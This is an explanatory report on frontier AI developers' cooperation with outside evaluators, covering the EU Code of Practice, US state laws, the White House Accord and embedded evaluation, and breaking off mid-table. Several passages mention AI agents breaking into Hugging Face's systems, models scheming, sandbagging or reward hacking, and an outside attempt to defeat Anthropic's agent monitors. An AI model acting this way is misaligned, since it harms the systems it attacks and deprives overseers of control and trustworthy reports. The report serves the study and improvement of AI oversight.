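# How frontier AI developers work with outside evaluators and share information about systemic risks

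## What external cooperation is and who takes part

External cooperation in AI safety is the work that frontier developers do with outsiders to find out how dangerous their models are and to share what they learn. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders test these companies' models, check their safety claims and investigate their accidents. The companies also warn one another about threats and notify governments when something goes wrong. The law now requires some of this cooperation, but much of it still depends on contracts and promises.

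### Systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from what the most advanced general-purpose AI models can do. Article 3(65) gives it three features. It is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and on to their customers.

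That definition moves with the frontier, but the legal presumption attached to it does not. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has consumed more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and they warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. The chapter belongs to the Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that the Commission released in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Developers who follow it must look for systemic risks of any kind, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must always assess four:

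- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. A model might talk a motivated beginner through the laboratory steps of growing a dangerous virus and correct the mistakes that would otherwise have stopped the attempt.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, counts the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.
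- Cyber offence. An attacker with modest skills might use a model to find an unknown flaw in the software of electricity companies, write the code that exploits it and run the attack against dozens of them at once.
- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. A campaign might have a model hold long, personally tailored conversations with millions of voters who do not know that they are talking to a machine.

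The Code's appendix also lists features that make such a risk worse: it may materialise faster than anyone can respond, it may be impossible to reverse, and a very small number of people may be enough to trigger it. Waiting for public harm is a bad way to learn about such a risk, so the evidence has to come before the harm occurs.

### Where the evidence is

Most of the earlier evidence is inside a few companies. The public uses a finished model with its safeguards on, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and security controls that keep it from causing harm. The developer also has unfinished versions, versions that only its own staff use, and "helpful-only" versions that answer even harmful requests. A helpful-only model gives a much better idea of what someone could do after getting past the refusals. The danger may also arise long before there is a product to test. Apollo Research's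 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the causes of the Hugging Face breach lay much earlier in development, so a test of the final version just before release could not have caught it.

For outside evaluators, access to a developer's records matters as much as access to its models. Training data and training code can help evaluators judge whether a model has learned to cheat or deceive because doing so earned it a better score. Logs show what the model did when nobody was watching closely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some testers the models' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, because deliberate underperformance on a test might be visible only there. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued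 in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that outsiders find out what the documents leave out by interviewing staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons not to publish all of this information. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are real, but they are also convenient for the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details should stay confidential, but observes that the public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test and that readers cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. It proposes the approach that other industries use for financial accounts and product safety, in which an independent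 expert sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

Outsiders can learn some things about a model without the developer's help, especially when the company has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists three assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen during 2025 in which the companies took no part. Evaluators working this way can test what a released model does, but they can't examine the training run, the internal versions or the company's own conduct.

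### The participants

Developers supply the material, and often only they have the equipment to use it. For example, OpenAI wanted to test whether a malicious actor could retrain its downloadable model gpt-oss to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, but few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such experiments. OpenAI reports that it therefore ran the experiments itself, asked outsiders to criticise the method, and changed the final procedure in response.

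An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that examines its models, safeguards or practices. The best known are small specialist organisations, several of them nonprofits. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and how much they could speed up AI research. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts access and free model use from developers, but no payment for risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI agents. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its plan to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

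Outside specialists can influence what developers measure even without running tests themselves. For example, SecureBio, which works on biological risk, has a set of questions about laboratory virology called the Virology Capabilities Test. It is one of the three most common public benchmarks in developers' biorisk evaluations, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch AI found that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic grading, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

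Commercial evaluators have more money behind them, but their relationships with developers are more complicated. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will evaluate and attack Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, and that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Goodfire, which develops tools for reading a model's internal workings, works even more closely with its client, OpenAI. Its work is useful, but closer to engineering support than to scrutiny. It will help debug models during training, and ITPro reports that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish.

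Government AI institutes are state bodies that test advanced models. The two most active in this account are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally named "AI Safety Institute". State institutes do not depend on fees from the companies they test, but they must compete with those companies for staff. The drafters of the European Commission's chapter cite UK AISI as the body that has done this successfully, through head-hunting and unusually high government pay. UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, whereas the European AI Office supervises developers under the AI Act and receives their documents. The drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

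Academics and other subject experts supply methods and knowledge of particular fields. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tested a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. University researchers also work on the standards. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has authors from Stanford, Cambridge, Oxford and MIT, as well as from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

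The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, where competitors exchange safety information. Because it belongs to the developers, it is useful for sharing what they know but is not an outside check on them.

### Looking in and sending out

Information moves between these parties in two directions, and the practical problems differ so much that it helps to keep them apart.

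In one direction, outsiders examine the developer and its models. They may test a model, which requires elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Outsiders may also do verification, which means checking whether a specific claim by the developer is true. Many of the claims worth checking appear in safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A risk report is its written case that the risk from its models is at a stated level. An audit is a broader, independent assessment of the company's systems and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" for verification and assessment together, provided that both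 draw on deep access to non-public information. An investigation starts from an event and works back to its causes.

The value of external cooperation depends on two terms of the arrangement, the access level and the redaction right. The access level is how much of a model, its surrounding information and the company's internal systems the evaluator may use. The redaction right is the developer's contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's report before publication. Broad access and freedom to publish can each be mistaken for candour, because an evaluator with broad access may be allowed to publish very little, and one that can publish freely may have barely examined the model.

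Developers also send information out. Information sharing is the voluntary exchange of warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, mostly with rivals and governments. Incident reporting is notifying an authority of a harmful or dangerous event, usually within a legal deadline. Here the developer already knows the facts, and the difficulty is getting it to disclose them. A company that reports a failure risks bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, which is presumably why the European Commission's chapter includes a recital that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to the same recital, information from the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be overwritten before the company realises that anything has happened. Companies therefore have to keep records in advance.

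The two directions also fail differently. An evaluator that gets too little access can say so in its report, if its contract allows, but people outside may never learn of a warning that a developer keeps to itself. Each direction can make up for some of the other's weakness. An outsider's test can uncover a danger that rival developers ought to hear about, and an incident report can bring in investigators, as happened after the Hugging Face breach.

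### From early access to desks inside the laboratory

Outside testing of frontier models in roughly its present form began with GPT-4 in March 2023. METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had early but limited access to that model and to Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces ARC's caveat that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and a chance for ARC to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). METR described its work with the companies as piloting "informal" procedures and said it had no formal arrangement for access. Governments joined in 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. Each ran its own tests, which covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. By the release of GPT-5 in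 August 2025, outside teams were testing models for long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Outside evaluators then began to examine the companies as well as their models. METR's list of assessments includes a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and, in March 2026, an attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

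The Hugging Face breach hastened the move to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the breach at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher has sued OpenAI. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take in embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR such access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware and office space there, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of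 embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will stay four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has agreed to six weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken in September of "employee-like access", but Von Arx objected that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

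## What laws, codes and company promises ask for

Only two of the main European and American laws, codes and agreements require frontier developers to bring in outsiders. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must have external evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they use outsiders, but not to use them. The other commitments are promises, including an accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

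### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it lets them do all the testing themselves. The duty to involve outsiders comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The Code describes the chapter as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, but states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

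One of the chapter's recitals sets out a "principle of cooperation". Signatories recognise that they can save effort by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and that they should work with the businesses that license or modify their models. They also recognise the importance of engaging experts and lay people from civil society and academia, and of cooperating with the European AI Office. This cooperation "may involve" agreements to share information about risks. The recital doesn't commit a company to anything specific, because it only guides how to read the commitments that follow.

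Appendix 3.5 is much firmer, stating that signatories "will ensure" that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. Qualified evaluators have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They also need proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets their work requires them to see. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse what they type into the model, or what the model answers, without their express permission. This protection is important because a developer that recorded the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

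The duty to involve outside evaluators applies to the full risk assessment, which signatories must complete at least before they put a model on the market. They must also run lighter evaluations earlier in development, at points they choose, but these need not involve outsiders. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test that used an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the duty did not yet apply.

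### Claiming that a model is "similarly safe"

The first exemption in Appendix 3.5 covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose that a developer released a model called Atlas in March 2026, after a full assessment in which outsiders tested it for biological and cyber risks. In November the developer wants to release Atlas Mini, a smaller and cheaper version, without hiring anyone. It would have to work through four questions:

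1. Is Atlas a safe reference model? It must have completed the full assessment with its risks judged acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer also needs enough visibility into the model, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.
2. Does Mini open up any materially different route to harm? The developer compares the two models' risk scenarios and finds none.
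3. Does Mini score no higher than Atlas on relevant lightweight benchmarks? On laboratory virology Mini scores 58% and Atlas 61%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, however, Mini scores 47% and Atlas only 39%.
4. Is there any other known difference, for instance in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk? Again the developer finds none.

Mini qualifies for the exemption on biological risk but probably not on cyber risk, because each risk is compared separately. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk, but it must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement error, so it would struggle to justify disregarding an eight-point gain. The developer would still need external evaluators for cyber offence.

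The exemption can also lapse. If someone later finds a way around Atlas's safeguards that makes its biological risk unacceptable, Atlas can no longer serve as the reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped for Mini.

For a smaller version of a tested model, this exemption is a sensible way to save scarce evaluators' time. But the developer chooses the benchmarks, runs them and judges which differences are material. A successor might match the old scores and still behave differently when left to work alone for hours, and that difference won't count as known if nobody has looked for it. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, so a company may be comparing its new model with one that no outsider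 ever tested. The company has to justify the exemption to the AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning, but the public may never see that reasoning.

The second exemption applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead without one, but it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help. The exemption is hard to avoid while there are so few specialist evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them never stops a release by itself.

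### Who signed and what the Commission can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

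Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

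These powers enforce the Act, not the Code, so the Commission can't fine a company simply for skipping Appendix 3.5. It would have to show that the company had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the model or reduce its risks, though a signatory that skipped the appendix would have a harder time defending itself.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that deal with "catastrophic risk". California's law defines this roughly as the danger that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois laws largely follow the same design.

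California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in the assessment. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no third parties took part. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

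Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

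The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions requirements for access, reporting, record-keeping and publication of the audit results, and an exemption for certain information from the state's freedom of information law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

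Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audits required by the Illinois law "safety audits of frontier AI models", which seems to overstate the duty. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, and much of what the law requires is that a company follow its own framework. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the framework must address the use of independent third-party evaluators. An auditor can therefore find out whether a company kept a promise in its framework to have outside virologists test every model before release. But if the company promised only an internal review, the auditor may confirm that the review took place without judging its quality.

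That is still an advance on disclosure alone. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended, and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms. Law firms disagree about the combined effect of three such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The laws do differ on audits, which only Illinois requires. But a developer is unlikely to keep a separate safety framework for Illinois, so an auditor working under that state's law will probably examine the one the company uses everywhere.

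Legislators argued mostly about who would be competent to audit. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained in May that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from auditing, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Amendments then clarified the auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and how proprietary information is protected. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's chief sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. He may be right about compliance audits, which resemble accountants' existing work, but few accountants could judge whether an evaluation of a model's biological capabilities brought out everything the model can do.

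Two California bills address the supply of examiners more directly. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require anyone who audits an AI system under a state law to enrol with a state agency from January 2027, give the audited company a written report and avoid conflicts of interest. It would not require any developer to undergo an audit.

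### The FRONTIER Act

A federal version, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925, is before Congress. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit twice a year by private "independent verification organizations" that CAISI had certified.

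The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July. Its duties vary with the developer's size. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Independent auditing is one of the bill's less divisive parts. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support it.

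The main dispute is over state law. Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Passing that version could have ended the Illinois audit duty before the first audit. On 19 November, however, Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Her revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

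The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and can introduce a stricter version, but Trump can still veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A developer planning its compliance for 2028 should assume it will need an auditor for Illinois.

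### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main clauses. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
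- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and sees that the company acts on them.

The board committee is useful because it gives an outside evaluator someone to report to above the managers who hired it. Otherwise, the accord provides little external oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Its main clauses also don't cover what the auditor may see, how often it must conduct audits or whether it may publish its findings. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write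 the standards for their own audits. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

### What developers' own frameworks promise

Developers had been making conditional promises for years before the accord. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provides for third-party evaluation if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities when a model reaches a dangerous capability level and the risk is material and unmitigated. This information may include evaluation results, "where appropriate".

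Some of these qualifiers are reasonable, since an outside test of a minor update may waste everyone's time. The EU Code makes a similar exception, but it sets conditions and requires the developer to justify the exception to a regulator. Under a company framework, the developer alone decides what is appropriate and usually doesn't have to explain a decision to skip outside testing.

Companies have often done more than these texts require. OpenAI gave several outside teams access to GPT-5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since brought in embedded evaluators. But companies can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a written duty, and the new state laws may discourage them from writing down firm commitments. California and Illinois require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a violation is much harder to prove against a company that promises outside testing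 "where appropriate" than against one that promises it for every model.

### The instruments compared

The table leaves out bills that have not become law.

| Instrument | Trigger | Evaluator | Access | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Full risk assessment, at least before market release, unless exempt | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk | "Adequate" access, information and time | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | None under the Code; for breaches of the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
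| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier model and revenue above $500 million | None required | No rule for evaluators | Safety framework and extent of third-party involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | None required | No rule for evaluators | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Frontier model and revenue above $500 million | Independent third party, every year | Set by statute | Audit results, under rules set by statute | Up to $3 million per violation |
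| White House Accord, since September 2026 | Signature | Independent auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company | Unspecified | Reports to a board committee | None |
| Company safety frameworks | Company's judgement | Company's choice | Company's choice | Company's choice | None directly; state penalties for large developers that break their published framework |

### Whether developers should set their own examination

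Critics object that voluntary terms let companies set their own tests. A company that picks the evaluator, the questions, the access level and the date can, without lying, arrange a test that it expects to pass. The accord is open to this objection on all four points. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, also argues in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is becoming harder as models become more powerful.

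The usual objection to binding standards is that they would come before the methods are mature, and it has some merit. Samwald and colleagues themselves describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge". During the debate on the Illinois bill, Ninia Linero of the industry association TechNet warned that private auditors would make "highly subjective" decisions about compliance. A statute that prescribed today's benchmarks could leave companies passing obsolete tests for years and might give the public more confidence than those tests deserve.

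But this is an argument against writing a test method into law, not against requiring that testers be independent, see enough to test properly and be able to publish what they find. Those requirements don't depend on knowing the best way to measure biological risk. The methods are also unlikely to mature if evaluators can examine only what developers choose to show them.

There are at least two ways to make the duty binding while the methods develop. One is to revise the rules often. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the EU chapter's drafters asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases. Another is to license verifiers and leave the methods to them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting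 a single public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and letting competing verifiers improve their methods for meeting it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

Licensing would limit whom developers can appoint, but if they choose and pay among several licensed verifiers, they still have a reason to prefer the most lenient one, and the verifiers know it. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency only if the government can detect poor work before a disaster exposes it. Fathom concedes part of this point and wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

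## Deciding what an outsider should examine

The rules mostly don't specify what an outsider should examine, so the developer usually has to choose the question. The best place to start is what the developer's own staff are likely to miss.

### Why internal teams miss risks

People who test a model often share the assumptions of the people who built it. A team might expect a would-be bioterrorist to need written instructions, for example. It would test whether the model supplies them, train the model to refuse, and see the results improve. The better results would make everyone more confident, even though nobody had checked whether the model would help someone work out why an experiment had failed. Brundage and colleagues call this groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Repeating the team's tests won't expose the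 gap, so the developer needs outsiders to design capability and safeguard tests from their own ideas of how harm might occur.

Commercial pressure affects what people do with a problem they have already noticed. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test, and a week before launch the model scores 61%. The team might honestly conclude that two of the questions were ambiguous and drop them, but it would not have looked for ambiguous questions if the score had been 55%. Someone who loses nothing if the launch is delayed should therefore verify the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains that assessors who rerun a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An audit can also examine who decided to drop the questions.

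Some tests require knowledge the company lacks. Its staff may not have access to the classified information needed to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. A government AI institute can run that capability test for them. Outsiders with unusual combinations of skills can also help. A CAISI team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

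A developer also sees little of its rivals' work. If its model starts to deceive testers, the developer can't easily tell whether the cause is a quirk of its own training or something that affects the whole industry. Evaluators and auditors who work with several companies can compare them and pass on what works, but they must not leak trade secrets.

Finally, no team has time to test everything, because a model can respond to an unlimited number of prompts, with many tools, over conversations of any length. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that no single research team can explore all the useful ideas for tests. Having many outsiders attack a model's safeguards extends the search, but the Forum warns that the most dangerous attacks may still be discovered only after release.

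### What each form of outside work can establish

| Form | Question | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do? | That the model can do something dangerous | Whether better elicitation would bring out more |
| Safeguard test | Can an attacker get past the protections? | That an attack works, and roughly how much effort it takes | Whether someone with more time or a new idea would succeed |
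| Verification | Is this particular claim true? | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Risks that the claim doesn't cover |
| Audit | Does the company meet a stated standard? | Whether practice matches the standard in the areas examined | Whether the standard is strict enough |
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | The causes of one event | How often similar events occur |

Tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If virologists get a model to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, they have shown that it can, whereas two weeks of failed attempts would not prove the model incapable. Results also depend on how the test is designed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and such a test could easily miss what a model can do with tools and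 several hours to work.

Verification includes several different kinds of checks. Rerunning a test can expose coding errors, or scores that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but if the test is badly designed, the new results will be misleading too. Reviewing the method can catch that problem. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests checking whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. But a reviewer who reads only the design won't notice mistakes in how the company ran the test. Outsiders can also review the company's whole argument for safety and look for faulty reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. That kind of review assesses the safeguards as designed, and they may perform differently under attack.

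All of these jobs require a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and "our model is safe" is too vague for that. In a September 2026 document, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and wants each claim to state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that a "safety case" combines such claims into one argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately.

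Apollo Research's work on scheming at OpenAI shows how to break a broad worry into claims of this kind. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer. Apollo can check this against training data and records of changes during training.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion. Apollo needs the existing results and the means to run tests of its own.
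- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. The evidence is in the behaviour that monitoring systems have flagged.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it. This is a claim about the monitoring systems, so Apollo has to examine those as well as the model.

A model could pass every test and still have misbehaved in internal use, so checking only one of these claims would leave most of the concern unresolved.

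In its September document, OpenAI asks for outside work in four areas. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists them as safety cases, critical safeguards, capabilities in each risk category, and serious incidents in which a model did not behave as intended. The list is good, but it does not include an audit of the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues recommend.

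Their reason is that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company, a mistake they call an "abstraction error". The public product may be well protected while staff use an internal model with much wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that chains many steps. Strong protections on the public service are little help if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly guarded server.

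### How much confidence an audit gives

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in how much the auditors take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence | What it can miss | Rough cost |
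|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through the developer's programming interface (API), some internal documents, and the company's word for much of the rest | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
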